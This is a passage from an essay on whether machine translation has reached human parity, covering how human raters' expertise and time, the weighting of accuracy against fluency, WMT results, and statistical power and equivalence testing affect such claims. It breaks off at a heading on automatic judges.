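GPT-4 was close to the junior and mid-level translators, but its score for major errors was about twice that of the senior translators. A company that compared it only with junior translators could have reported rough parity, while a comparison with only senior translators would have shown a large human lead. The model dates from late 2023, so the table is weak evidence of how current systems would do, but its finding that human translators differ is more lasting.

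Seniority is an imperfect guide to quality, though. In translations between English and Russian, the junior translators had an accuracy penalty of 8.52 and the senior ones 15.81, almost the same as GPT-4's 15.82. If the researchers had tested only this language pair, they could have concluded that GPT-4 equaled senior translators, even though it was much less accurate than the junior ones.

Translators' job titles are therefore not enough evidence to claim that a machine matches the best available translators. Researchers could have several experienced translators work on one set of texts, ask skilled raters to judge the results, and then compare the machine with the highest-rated translator on different texts. Using different texts matters because that translator may partly have been lucky with the first texts or raters.

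A similar problem affects attempts to build a better translation from existing ones. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) took two human translations of 1,997 sentences and kept whichever version of each sentence had the higher accuracy rating. The average rose from 85.3 for WMT's reference to 92.8 for the combination. Some of the gain is probably real, since each translator may have handled different sentences well. But ratings contain random variation, and picking the higher of two ratings would raise the average even if the translations were equally good. If the variation is independent and roughly follows a bell curve, the expected gain is:

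gain = σ ÷ √π ≈ 0.56σ

If the random variation in a single rating had a standard deviation of about 13 points, that would be enough to produce the whole 7.5-point increase. Rating the chosen sentences again would show how much of the increase was real.

### Translations with time for revision

Experts with plenty of time can do better than ordinary paid translators. For *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023), Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues had two practicing translators who were also translation scholars produce a new Czech version of the 130 English articles from WMT's 2020 test. One wrote a draft, and the other compared it with the source and commented on it. They discussed each disagreement until both were satisfied and neither could think of a better solution. Zouhar and colleagues call the result an "optimal reference translation" but acknowledge that perfect translations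 probably don't exist.

Eleven raters compared the revised translation with three translations from an agency, one of which was edited machine output, using excerpts from 20 of the articles. The raters were professional translators, translation students and people without translation training. The revised translation had the highest average score in every category, and an ordinary translation scored higher overall in only about 4 to 6 percent of cases. The edited machine output came second, ahead of the other two agency translations.

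The ordinary translations had errors that a careful second reader would probably have caught. One translated a hospital's "chief medical officer" as a director at the health ministry, and another changed Professor Grubb's name to Brubb. The translators were professionals, so the label "professional human translation" is little guarantee of accuracy.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Raters said they could sometimes recognize a particular translation by its habits, such as leaving foreign names unchanged. When raters did prefer an ordinary translation, the researchers usually concluded that the rater was wrong. Their examples are convincing, but one of the researchers was also one of the two experts and had helped produce the translation they were defending.

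The quality of such a translation is also harder to measure. Scores from different raters had a correlation of 0.50 for the worst of the four translations but only 0.13 for the revised one. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the correlation was low because the revised translation's scores varied so little. Professionals gave all the translations an average of 5.0 out of 6, while raters without training gave them 5.8, which left little room to score excellent work higher. Researchers who pay a lot for a revised translation could waste the money if they hire raters who can't tell it from an ordinary one.

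*Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) compared human reference translations from ordinary vendors, a high-quality vendor and translation scholars. Automatic metrics worked best with the high-quality vendor's translations, even though people considered the scholars' better. For a claim about human ability, however, human judgments of a translation matter more than how well it works with a metric.

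Zouhar and colleagues did not rate any machine translations, so their experiment can't show how a machine would compare with the revised version. Saying that a machine matched that version would be a much stronger claim than saying it matched an agency's usual work, because the revised version shows what experts can achieve when they have time to discuss and revise. A machine might fall short of that standard and still be better than nearly every translation a client could buy.

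## Accuracy, fluency and the time raters spend

One translation can convey the source's meaning more fully than another and still read worse. When human and machine translations differ in this way, which one is rated higher depends on which qualities the raters score and how much each counts. It can also depend on how long the raters look, since people who spend half a minute on a paragraph may overlook many small faults.

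### How ESA directs attention to meaning

Most WMT ratings now come from ESA, in which raters mark errors and then score the segment. An error is major if it seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read or less useful. Marking errors reminds raters of a translation's faults before they score it. The official ranking uses only their scores, whereas MQM scores are determined by the marked errors. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which introduced ESA, reports that it was 32 percent faster than MQM. A score calculated from the marked errors alone worked less well.

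Labels on the scale define a score of 0 as a translation that preserves no meaning, 33 as one that preserves some, 66 as one that preserves most, and 100 as a perfect translation. Popov and colleagues argue in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that these labels bias the ratings toward accuracy.

Suppose one translation conveys every fact in stiff, foreign-sounding prose, and another reads beautifully but leaves out a detail. By the labels, the stiff translation belongs above 66, however badly it reads, because it preserves all the meaning, while the fluent one belongs near 66 because it preserves only most of it. Raters will probably deduct points for bad prose, but they have to decide how many without guidance from the labels.

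### Scoring the two qualities separately

Popov and colleagues developed RATE, a method that measures accuracy and fluency separately. They used English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 test, taking the human reference and the output of the seven highest-rated machine systems. The sample had 497 segments of news, fiction, social media posts and speech. The raters were 13 professional translators with degrees in linguistics or translation. Each had passed an editing test that required fact-checking, and then an interview.

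The translators marked each error, assigned it to one of about ten categories and rated its severity from 1 to 5. They then scored the segment's accuracy and fluency separately, each out of 100. They had no time pressure, and the same person judged all eight translations of a segment.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 |
| Dubformer (machine) | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 |
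| Claude 3.5 (machine) | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 |
| Unbabel Tower (machine) | 76.06 | 81.05 | 78.56 |
| Yandex (machine) | 73.87 | 82.82 | 78.34 |
| GPT-4 (machine) | 78.12 | 74.81 | 76.47 |
| Online-G (machine) | 71.48 | 77.26 | 74.37 |
| Llama 3 (machine) | 71.36 | 68.98 | 70.17 |

Two machines were more accurate than the human translator, but none was as fluent. If accuracy makes up a share w of the total score and fluency makes up the rest, the human lead over Dubformer's system is:

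human lead = (80.81 − 83.65)w + (87.08 − 84.08)(1 − w) = 3.00 − 5.84w

The machine's lead reaches zero when w, the weight on accuracy, is about 0.51. Using the same raters' scores for the same translations, researchers would put the machine 2.84 points ahead if they counted only accuracy and the human 3 points ahead if they counted only fluency. They would report a tie if they weighted the two equally.

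The translators treated accuracy and fluency as different qualities. Their accuracy scores tended to fall as the number of errors in meaning rose (a correlation of −0.65) and were less closely related to other errors (−0.21). Their fluency scores were more closely related to other errors (−0.61) than to errors in meaning (−0.27).

The boundary between accuracy and fluency is partly a matter of definition. The raters' instructions include a Russian sentence that seems to say an actress will play both Lois Lane and Clark Kent. The instructions classify this as a fluency error because the reader can guess what the sentence means, but another evaluator might reasonably call it a mistranslation.

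Counting errors requires a similar choice of weights. Mistranslations had an average severity of 3.99 on the five-point scale, and fluency errors averaged 2.80. When the researchers converted these ratings to MQM's categories, they classed errors of severity 4 or 5 as major and those of severity 2 or 3 as minor. A mistranslation of severity 4 then counts for 5 points and an awkward phrase of severity 3 counts for 1. Adding up the severities instead would give the same two errors 4 points and 3.

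With MQM's weights, the human translation came third, with 9.38 penalty points, behind Dubformer's system (8.21) and Claude 3.5 (9.27). When the severities were added up instead, it came second, and the differences among these three were not significant. Neither weighting is right for every text. Popov and colleagues suggest that fluency may matter more than perfect accuracy in fiction and social media posts, but a reader of safety instructions would presumably care more about accuracy.

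### Six minutes or 34 seconds

The researchers also collected ESA ratings of these translations from in-house raters, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but did not need to be translators. The table compares these raters with the professional translators and with WMT's original raters.

| | Professional translators | In-house raters | WMT raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translated segment | 6.31 minutes | 2.46 minutes | 34 seconds |
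| Errors marked per segment | 4.66 | 3.34 | 0.65 |
| Major errors marked per segment | 1.74 | 1.68 | 0.22 |
| Human translation's overall score | 83.94 | 73.00 | 89.05 |
| Dubformer's overall score | 83.87 | 76.01 | 90.49 |

The professionals took a median of 14.39 minutes to rate each translation of a news segment, and the segments averaged about 50 words. Someone who translates 2,500 words in an eight-hour day would translate 50 words in about 10 minutes. At the professionals' overall median pace, the experiment's 3,976 ratings would take about 418 hours, compared with 38 hours at the pace of WMT's raters. An organizer who has to cover more than a dozen language pairs can't easily use raters who work that slowly.

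But WMT's faster ratings did little to show which translation was better. On this sample, WMT's raters placed seven of the eight translations in one statistical group, while the professionals' average scores divided the eight into seven groups. By the 2018 study's definition, the WMT ratings put six machines at human parity, including GPT-4, which the professionals scored more than 7 points below the human translation.

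Closer scrutiny did not in itself favor the human translation. On the ESA scale, Dubformer led it by 1.4 points among WMT's raters and by 3.0 points among the in-house raters. The lead barely changed when two more in-house raters scored each segment. That 3.0-point lead is close to the 2.8-point lead the professionals gave Dubformer for accuracy alone, which suggests that the in-house raters were mostly scoring accuracy, as instructed in the labels. The human translation matched Dubformer only when the professionals scored fluency separately and the researchers gave it half the weight.

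### What caused the difference

The professional translators differed from WMT's raters in too many ways for the experiment to show which difference mattered. The translators had different qualifications, used a different method, took about 11 times as long and earned twice the in-house raters' hourly wage. Popov and colleagues say they could not afford to have the same people use every method.

The in-house raters used nearly the same method as WMT's raters but marked five times as many errors, so RATE's categories can't explain that increase. But the in-house raters also had extra examples of Russian errors, saw all eight translations of a segment in one task and took more than four times as long. Having more time may help ordinary raters find more errors, or careful raters may choose to take longer. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign different time limits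 to raters from the same group.

The in-house raters marked almost as many major errors as the professionals. Nearly all the difference was in smaller errors, so a researcher who mainly wants to catch major errors might not need professional translators. But smaller errors may decide a close comparison between a good human translation and a good machine one.

Raters who mark more errors are not necessarily more accurate, because those who expect to find errors may object to trivial things. The professionals do seem to have been thorough, since they found 90 percent of the errors WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's raters found only 21 percent of the errors the professionals had marked. But the calculation inflates the 90 percent figure by counting any segment in which WMT's raters marked nothing as a perfect match. If half the segments had no such marks, the professionals would have needed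 to find only 80 percent of the errors in the other half to average 90 percent overall.

The experiment covers one language pair, one human translation and systems from 2024. Five of the paper's six authors work at Yandex, the Russian technology company whose system was among those rated. That system ranked sixth for accuracy and third for fluency, so a score that gives fluency more weight helps it. It ranked fifth with MQM's weights and fourth with the severities added up. This doesn't affect the comparison between the human translation and Dubformer's, but it is a reason for other researchers to repeat the work.

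### Why one score hides a trade-off

The difference between the human translation and Dubformer's may reflect a trade-off between accuracy and naturalness that no translator can avoid entirely. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) use information theory to prove that this trade-off exists, and demonstrate it in the systems submitted to WMT in 2024.

An invented example shows one way such a trade-off can arise. Suppose a Chinese word can mean "home" or "residence". In comparable English articles, "home" is the right choice 60 percent of the time and "residence" 40 percent, but nothing in the Chinese text indicates which one fits. If a translator writes "home" in a share q of cases, the expected share of correct choices is:

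accuracy = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

| Use of "home" in the translations | Correct choices | Difference from normal English usage |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 30 points too low |
| 60% | 52% | None |
| 100% | 60% | 40 points too high |

Always writing "home" is the most accurate strategy, but it removes "residence" from the translations and makes their vocabulary less varied than that of ordinary English. To use both words as often as English writers do, the translator has to guess, and accuracy falls from 60 to 52 percent. If a photograph or a later paragraph showed which word was right, the translator could be both accurate and natural.

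The table also fits a pattern that Flamich and colleagues say their theory helps explain. When developers tune a system to score well on an accuracy metric such as BLEU, its translations at first become more natural too, but tuning it too closely to the metric can make naturalness fall sharply. In the example, a system that increases its use of "home" from 30 to 60 percent becomes both more accurate and more natural. Beyond 60 percent, it becomes more accurate but less like normal English.

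Naturalness in this example is a property of many translations taken together, so a rater who sees only one paragraph might find nothing wrong with "home". Popov and colleagues' raters scored fluency one segment at a time, so they would notice an awkward phrase but probably not that "residence" was too rare across a thousand articles. Their fluency scores may therefore miss part of what Flamich and colleagues mean by naturalness.

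A weak translator can improve in both accuracy and fluency despite the trade-off between them. Dubformer's system, for example, was far ahead of Llama 3 in both. The trade-off arises between translations that are already good, which are also the ones that claims of human parity are about.

A single score can't represent this choice, because different combinations produce the same average. An average of 84 could come from 84 for both accuracy and fluency, or from 81 for accuracy and 87 for fluency. Flamich and colleagues recommend plotting each system on a plane, with accuracy on one axis and naturalness on the other. One translation is better than another under every weighting only if it scores higher on both axes.

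By that standard, the human translation in the Russian experiment was better than five of the seven machine translations. Whether it was better than the other two, by Dubformer and Claude 3.5, depends on what the reader needs. Plotting accuracy and fluency on a plane doesn't settle every comparison, but it prevents researchers from settling one with undisclosed weights.

### Where machines stood against human references

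WMT's official comparisons still rely on single scores. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human reference was in the top group in seven of 11 language pairs. In 2025, it was in the top group in six of 15. The texts and languages differed between the two years, so these totals don't measure how much machines improved.

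The table shows Kocmi and colleagues' 2025 results, except for English to Italian, which had no human reference. "Ahead" and "behind" mean that the human translation was significantly better or worse than the top-scoring machine. The scores for Japanese to Chinese and English to Korean are MQM penalties, written as negative numbers, so the score closer to zero is better.

| Language pair | Human | Best machine | Human result | Raters |
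|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Ahead | Professional translators |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Ahead | Professional translators |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Ahead | Translators or linguists |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Ahead | Paid crowd |
| Japanese to Chinese | −3.5 | −4.4 | Ahead | Professional translators |
| English to Korean | −1.9 | −2.5 | Level | Professional translators |
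| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Behind | Paid crowd |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Behind | Paid crowd |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | Behind | Mixed university group |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Behind | Paid crowd |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | Behind | Mixed university group |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Behind | Paid crowd |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Behind | Translators or linguists |
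| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | Behind | Mixed university group |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Behind | Paid crowd |

The paid crowd were bilingual speakers who had performed well on the data company Toloka AI's platform. The group from Charles University in Prague included linguists, annotators, researchers and students. Members of both groups were paid but did not have to be professional translators.

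The human translation was ahead or level in five of the six pairs rated by professional translators or by translators and linguists. It was ahead in one of the nine pairs rated by the crowd or the university group. If the type of rater made no difference and the pairs were independent, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time.

This pattern fits the experiments in which professionals rated human translations more favorably than other raters did, but the languages could also explain it. Icelandic and Estonian have relatively few speakers, so machines have less text to learn from. Different agencies translated the texts into different languages, and some probably did better work than others. Translations into Chinese don't fit the pattern. WMT describes the raters for Chinese and Japanese in the same way, yet ten machines scored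 higher than the human in Chinese. WMT could test whether the raters matter by asking professional translators to rate a sample of the Russian or Serbian translations again.

The time raters spent doesn't explain the pattern. In the ESA language pairs with a human reference, raters spent a median of about 76 seconds per segment where the human was ahead and 79 where the human was behind. But some raters were very fast. The two for English to Ukrainian took a median of 23 seconds per segment, or 0.3 seconds per source word. Someone reading the English at 200 words a minute would use all of that time and have none left for the Ukrainian.

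Kocmi and colleagues found that neither raters' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed. But agreement depends partly on how different the translations are. The three raters for Egyptian Arabic had a correlation of 0.96, but they were comparing systems whose average scores ranged from about 1 to 77. Many of those systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, which a speaker would notice quickly. Among the 39 raters for English to Chinese, who compared much more closely matched systems, the correlation was only 0.23.

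The result for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, shows why the scores matter as well as the ranking. The best machine scored 9.8 and the human translator 9.6, a statistically significant difference. On the ESA scale, 33 means that a translation preserves some of the meaning, so taken literally, these scores mean that both translations were nearly useless. The human translation may have been very poor, or the raters may have used the scale incorrectly. The raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with one another, so the result is little evidence that a machine can translate into Maasai as well as a competent person.

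### Fiction and idiomatic writing

The overall results combine several types of text, which can hide differences between them. On fiction, the top-ranked machine scored 98.6 for Serbian and 98.3 for Chinese, so the scale would have let even a perfect human translation lead by less than 2 points. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that raters who look for errors may give high scores to a technically correct translation that doesn't capture the author's voice or give readers much pleasure. The professionals who strongly preferred published literary translations in 2024 had been told to consider style.

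In an additional test of the 2025 Serbian translations, a machine translation researcher with experience in human translation rated nine versions of 40 documents again. The researcher marked errors and also good writing, meaning passages that departed from the English wording but kept its full meaning and sounded completely natural. These passages made up about 4.2 percent of the human translation and about 3.5 percent of each of the two best machine translations. For most of the other systems, the share was around 1 percent or less.

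Subtracting errors and adding idiomatic passages put the human translation third, up from sixth in the official ranking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still came first. A machine translation also scored highest for idiomatic passages, at 5.7 percent, but it had many grammatical errors.

This was one person's judgment of a small sample, and how much to add for a good passage is as debatable as any other weight. The researcher also found signs of careless work in the official ratings, including nonexistent words left unmarked and correct passages marked as errors. Some of the change in ranking may therefore come from more careful reading rather than the credit for idiomatic writing.

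### The 2026 changes

For 2026, WMT planned to have raters compare translations directly. The conference program in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the resulting paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Direct comparison may help raters express small preferences, as it did for the students judging literary translations.

But WMT also planned to leave many language pairs without a human reference and to encourage human translators to create the other references by editing machine output. Comparisons with those edited references would have the same limits as the 2020 English-to-Czech test, whose reference was also edited machine output.

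WMT also planned to give systems instructions with each text, such as to write formally, use a glossary or reproduce the slang and drawn-out spellings of a social media post. Failing to follow them would count as an error. Raters can then judge style against a stated purpose, so a translation that preserves every fact can still lose points for the wrong tone. For a fair comparison, the human translators would need the same instructions.

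## When a tie is evidence of equal quality

Hassan and colleagues defined human parity so that a statistical tie qualifies, even if the ratings were too few or too erratic to reveal a difference. Läubli and colleagues noted in 2018 that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, which the definition doesn't require.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. A test with 80 percent power, a common target, has a 20 percent chance of missing that difference, which is called a false negative. Low power makes it harder to show that one system beats another, so researchers who want to show this have a reason to collect more ratings. Researchers who want to show parity have the opposite incentive, because they are more likely to find no significant difference with fewer ratings.

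*What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) found errors in more segments of the machine translations than of the professional ones, but the difference was not significant. The paper acknowledges that this could mean either that the two were equally good or that the sample was too small. In German-to-English translation, for example, the human translator left something out of 1 of 150 segments. Even if the machine had done so in 7 of 150, a standard exact test would not have found a significant difference.

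### Distinct sentences and total ratings

Microsoft's study rated each system on only 181 distinct sentences, 92 of them originally Chinese. Each system had at least 1,827 ratings, but Graham and colleagues point out that this total included quality-control items. Without them, each system had about 1,629 ratings, or nine per sentence.

Rating the same sentence again helps to average out differences between raters, but it reveals nothing about how well the system translates other sentences. If each rating's error is independent, the uncertainty in a system's average score is:

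standard error = √(s² ÷ distinct sentences + r² ÷ total ratings)

Here s is the standard deviation of quality from one sentence to another, and r is the standard deviation among ratings of the same translation. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, give estimates for WMT's 2021 ratings that work out to about 14 points for s and 26 for r. With these values, the standard errors would be:

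181 sentences rated nine times: √(14² ÷ 181 + 26² ÷ 1,629) ≈ 1.2 points

1,629 sentences rated once: √(14² ÷ 1,629 + 26² ÷ 1,629) ≈ 0.7 points

The same number of ratings gives a much less certain average when the ratings cover few sentences. A reader who sees only that there were 1,827 ratings will take the tie as stronger evidence than it is.

Graham and colleagues make a similar criticism of the people who challenged Microsoft's claim. Läubli and colleagues sampled only 55 articles, and neither they nor Toral and colleagues discussed statistical power.

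### The power analysis and the repeated evaluation

In *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2020), Graham, Haddow and Koehn calculated the power of the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which WMT uses to compare systems. They measured the difference between two systems as the probability that a translation from one scores lower than a translation from the other, which is 50 percent if the systems are equal. The table shows how often the test would detect four differences, from large to very small.

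| Distinct translations per system | 40% | 44% | 47% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 44% | 19% | 8% | 6% |
| 110 | 73% | 34% | 12% | 6% |
| 385 | Over 99% | 82% | 30% | 8% |
| 1,485 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 81% | 16% |
| 2,970 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98% | 27% |

In Microsoft's ratings of original Chinese sentences, the difference between the human translation and Combo-5 was 43.5 percent on this measure. With 92 sentences, a test would detect a difference of about that size less than a third of the time. A tie was therefore the most likely outcome on that half of the text, even if the human translation was better by that much.

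Graham and colleagues set a minimum of about 385 distinct translations for their own evaluation. Combo-6 was slightly closer to the human translation, at 44.6 percent, and would require about 460 by their table. They recruited 131 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work platform, and discarded about half of the 13,214 ratings because the workers who gave them failed the quality checks. The workers scored the sentences and also gave each article a single score.

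| | Human translation | Edited Google Translate output | Combo-6 | Distinct items per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in context | 80.3 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 863–904 |
| Whole articles | 78.9 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 106–114 |

The human translation scored significantly higher than Combo-6 on sentences, but there were no significant differences on whole articles. By Microsoft's definition, Combo-6 therefore fell short of human parity on sentences and reached it on articles. Yet the human translation's standardized lead over Combo-6 was slightly larger for articles (0.134) than for sentences (0.107). Graham and colleagues conclude that the article test had too little statistical power to show the difference.

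They do accept the tie between Combo-6 and the edited Google Translate output on sentences, because that comparison had enough data. This is reasonable if the aim is to rule out a moderate difference. With about 900 sentences, their test would detect a difference of 46 percent about five times in six, but a difference of 47 percent only about three times in five, so it could easily have missed a small difference.

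### How likely the article result was

The 55-article experiment found a significant difference, so a false negative is not a concern, but its statistical power still affects how to interpret the result. The professional translators chose the human version as more accurate in 104 of the 178 article comparisons that did not end in a tie (58 percent).

With 178 choices, one side needs at least 103 for a significant result. If translators really prefer the human version 58 percent of the time, they will choose it about 103 times on average, so the result will often fall just short. The test's power is about 57 percent, which means that an identical experiment would fail to find the difference more than four times in ten. If p is the true share of choices for the human version, the number of untied choices needed for 80 percent power is approximately:

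n = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5))²

| True preference for the human version | Power with 178 choices | Choices needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 8% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 27% | 780 |
| 58% | 57% | 300 |
| 60% | 77% | 190 |
| 65% | 98% | 85 |

A test with low power can also exaggerate the differences it does find. If the true preference is 55 percent, a human lead in an experiment with 178 choices will be significant only if chance pushes the observed share to 58 percent or higher. The translators' real preference may therefore be weaker than 58 percent, so a repeat of the experiment should include more than 300 choices.

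On single sentences, where the translators had no significant preference, they chose the human version 86 times out of 189. Testing whether context changed their preferences requires comparing the two results directly, using the overall share of choices for the human version, 190 out of 367, or 0.518:

z = (0.584 − 0.455) ÷ √(0.518 × 0.482 × (1/178 + 1/189)) ≈ 2.5

If every choice were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. But each rater made many choices, and different raters judged the same articles, so the evidence is probably weaker than that. The difference is still better evidence that context had an effect than the fact that only one of the two results was significant.

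### Testing for equivalence

Researchers can show that any difference between two translators is too small to matter, but they can't prove that the two are exactly equal, because a difference too small to measure is always possible. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method. Researchers first choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and then test whether they can rule out a larger difference in either direction.

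Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe an equivalent check that uses a confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. If the margin is Δ and the 90 percent confidence interval runs from L to U, the researchers can claim equivalence if:

−Δ < L and U < Δ

Drug regulators use the same logic for generic medicines. A generic passes if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of its absorption to the original drug's lies between 0.80 and 1.25. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends a stricter 95 percent interval.

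For the translators' choices, let the human lead be the human version's share of untied choices minus 50 percentage points. The approximate interval, before converting to percentage points, is:

(p − 0.5) ± 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For articles, this is 0.0843 ± 0.0608. The table applies a margin of 5 percentage points to the two real results and to two invented ones.

| Choices for the human version | Human lead in points, with 90% interval | Conclusion |
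|---|---|---|
| Articles: 104 of 178 | 8.4 (2.4 to 14.5) | Human ahead, but perhaps by less than the margin |
| Single sentences: 86 of 189 | −4.5 (−10.5 to 1.5) | Unresolved |
| Invented: 430 of 860 | 0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | Equivalent |
| Invented: 5,200 of 10,000 | 2.0 (1.2 to 2.8) | Human ahead by too little to matter |

The single-sentence result would count as human parity under Microsoft's definition, but it doesn't show equivalence, because the data are compatible with translators choosing the machine's sentences 60 percent of the time. Even an 89 to 89 split of the 178 choices could not show equivalence within 5 points, since the interval would extend 6.2 points on each side. If translators had no preference, researchers would need about 860 untied choices for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within that margin.

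Choosing the margin requires judgment. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking, among other things, how small a result would still change a decision. A publisher might ask how large a human lead would justify a translator's fee. Researchers should set the margin before they see the data. Otherwise, someone with the single-sentence result could pick a margin of 11 points and claim that the machine was equivalent.

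Someone who only needs to know that the machine isn't meaningfully worse can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the human lead is below the margin. This test and an equivalence test can give very different results when the machine is better than people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) examines tests of whether a language model can replace human annotators. In its simulations, models that were better than people passed 98.4 percent of the time under a non-inferiority rule and 3.0 percent under an equivalence rule. Showing equivalence also took substantially more data.

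Neither test corrects for raters who can't see the difference. If half of the raters' choices were effectively random, a true preference of 58 percent would appear as 54 percent, and a large enough sample would wrongly show equivalence within 5 points. Researchers can guard against this by including a third translation known to be slightly worse than the human one. If the raters don't notice that it is worse, a tie between the human and the machine is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

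### The cost of larger samples

Wei and colleagues examined 4,004 comparisons that Microsoft had made between machine translation systems over two years, with about 600 direct-assessment ratings per system. For each translation direction, they estimated the smallest score difference that the comparisons could detect reliably. In the ten directions with the most comparisons, this threshold ranged from 1.0 to 4.4 points on the 100-point scale. In nine of those ten, the typical difference between two systems was too small to detect reliably.

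In Microsoft's 2018 results, the human translation and Combo-6 differed by half a point, which would have been too small to detect in any of these translation directions. The human translation's lead on original Chinese text was 2.8 points, close to the smallest difference that the later Chinese-to-English comparisons could reliably detect, 2.6 points, and those comparisons used far more distinct ratings than 92 sentences can provide.

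Wei and colleagues estimate that a notable increase in statistical power requires at least two to three times as many ratings. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many. Using automatic scores to reduce noise helps only a little. For WMT's 2021 ratings, even a perfect automatic metric would have made each human rating only as informative as 1.3 ratings without it, because most of the variation came from the raters.

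Careful raters take a long time to rate large samples. At the median pace of the professional translators in the English-to-Russian test by Popov and colleagues, rating 385 segments in two versions would take about 81 hours, and rating 1,485 would take about 312. At the pace of WMT's raters, it would take 7 and 28 hours. But professionals may need fewer ratings. If they see a difference that is twice as large relative to the noise, they need only about a quarter as many ratings to detect it.

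Researchers can save some money by stopping early when the result is clear. But they can't check after every batch and stop at the first significant result, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent checks at the 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Wei and colleagues simulated a design with three planned checks, a stricter threshold of 2.21 percent, and a rule to stop if the difference looked too small to reach significance. This design achieved the usual power with about 990 ratings per comparison instead of 1,200.

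Stopping an experiment because the difference looks small would be a poor way to test for human parity, since that is when researchers need more ratings to tell a small difference from none. They should report such a comparison as unresolved. Stopping at that point makes sense for a company choosing between two systems, since it may not care which of two similar ones it uses.

### How to use a limited budget

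In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested ways of allocating ratings. They collected nearly 140,000 MQM segment ratings from professional translators and simulated smaller studies by repeatedly sampling these ratings. They then checked how often a second study ranked systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference.

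Having the same person rate every system's version of a document was the most effective step. For English to German, this roughly doubled the chance that a second study would agree with the first, compared with assigning translations without any such rule. Freitag and colleagues also found that using the same raters across systems made comparisons more accurate.

When the number of ratings is fixed, Riley and colleagues recommend having one person rate each translation and covering as many documents as possible. Studies that did this were consistently more stable than studies that used two raters on half as many documents. This agrees with the standard-error formula, since adding sentences reduces both sources of uncertainty while repeating a rating reduces only one. Microsoft did the opposite, collecting nine ratings per sentence. Riley and colleagues also found that dividing the work equally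 among raters made the English-to-German results more stable but the English-to-Chinese results less stable.

Showing evaluators several translations at once can produce more ratings for the same budget. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score ten English-to-Japanese translations, one of them human. When the translators saw three versions together instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, enough for about 45 percent more ratings in the same time. Their scores also agreed more closely. However, they marked fewer errors per segment, 1.5 instead of 1.9, so they may have saved some of the time by reading less carefully.

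The human translation ranked fifth when the translators saw one version at a time and third when they saw three at once. It trailed the top-scoring system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 4.9 points in the first case and 1.9 in the second. The experiment had only 97 source segments, so this change could be due to chance, but it suggests that the number of versions shown together can affect the result of a comparison between AI and human work, as well as its cost.

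The advice to collect one rating per item doesn't always apply. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied ratings of whether online comments and chatbot conversations were toxic, offensive or unsafe. Even careful raters disagree about such questions, and researchers may want to measure the range of opinion. For several measures, the most economical design used dozens of ratings per item.

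Simulations show how much researchers can overestimate statistical power by treating each rating as if it came from a different person. In one dataset, the same group of people had rated each batch of 20 comments. Simulations that ignored this needed 500 ratings to detect a difference in accuracy between two models, while those that accounted for it needed 2,500.

Translation studies often have very few raters. In Toral's 2020 experiment, the English-to-German tie was based on the ratings of two translators. Having each person judge both translations cancels out how strict that person is overall, but not a personal taste for literal or free translation. Adding a thousand more sentences would measure those two people's preferences more precisely without showing whether other translators share them. Graham and colleagues recommend reporting the number of distinct translations alongside the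 total number of ratings, and readers also need the number of raters to judge how strongly a tie supports equal quality.

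## Automatic judges in place of human raters

Careful human raters are slow and expensive. An automatic judge, either a trained metric or a language model that scores output in place of a person, can rate a whole test cheaply. But researchers decide which judges to trust by how well their scores agree with human ratings, so a judge can do well because it misses the same errors the human raters missed.

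### How an automatic judge produces a score

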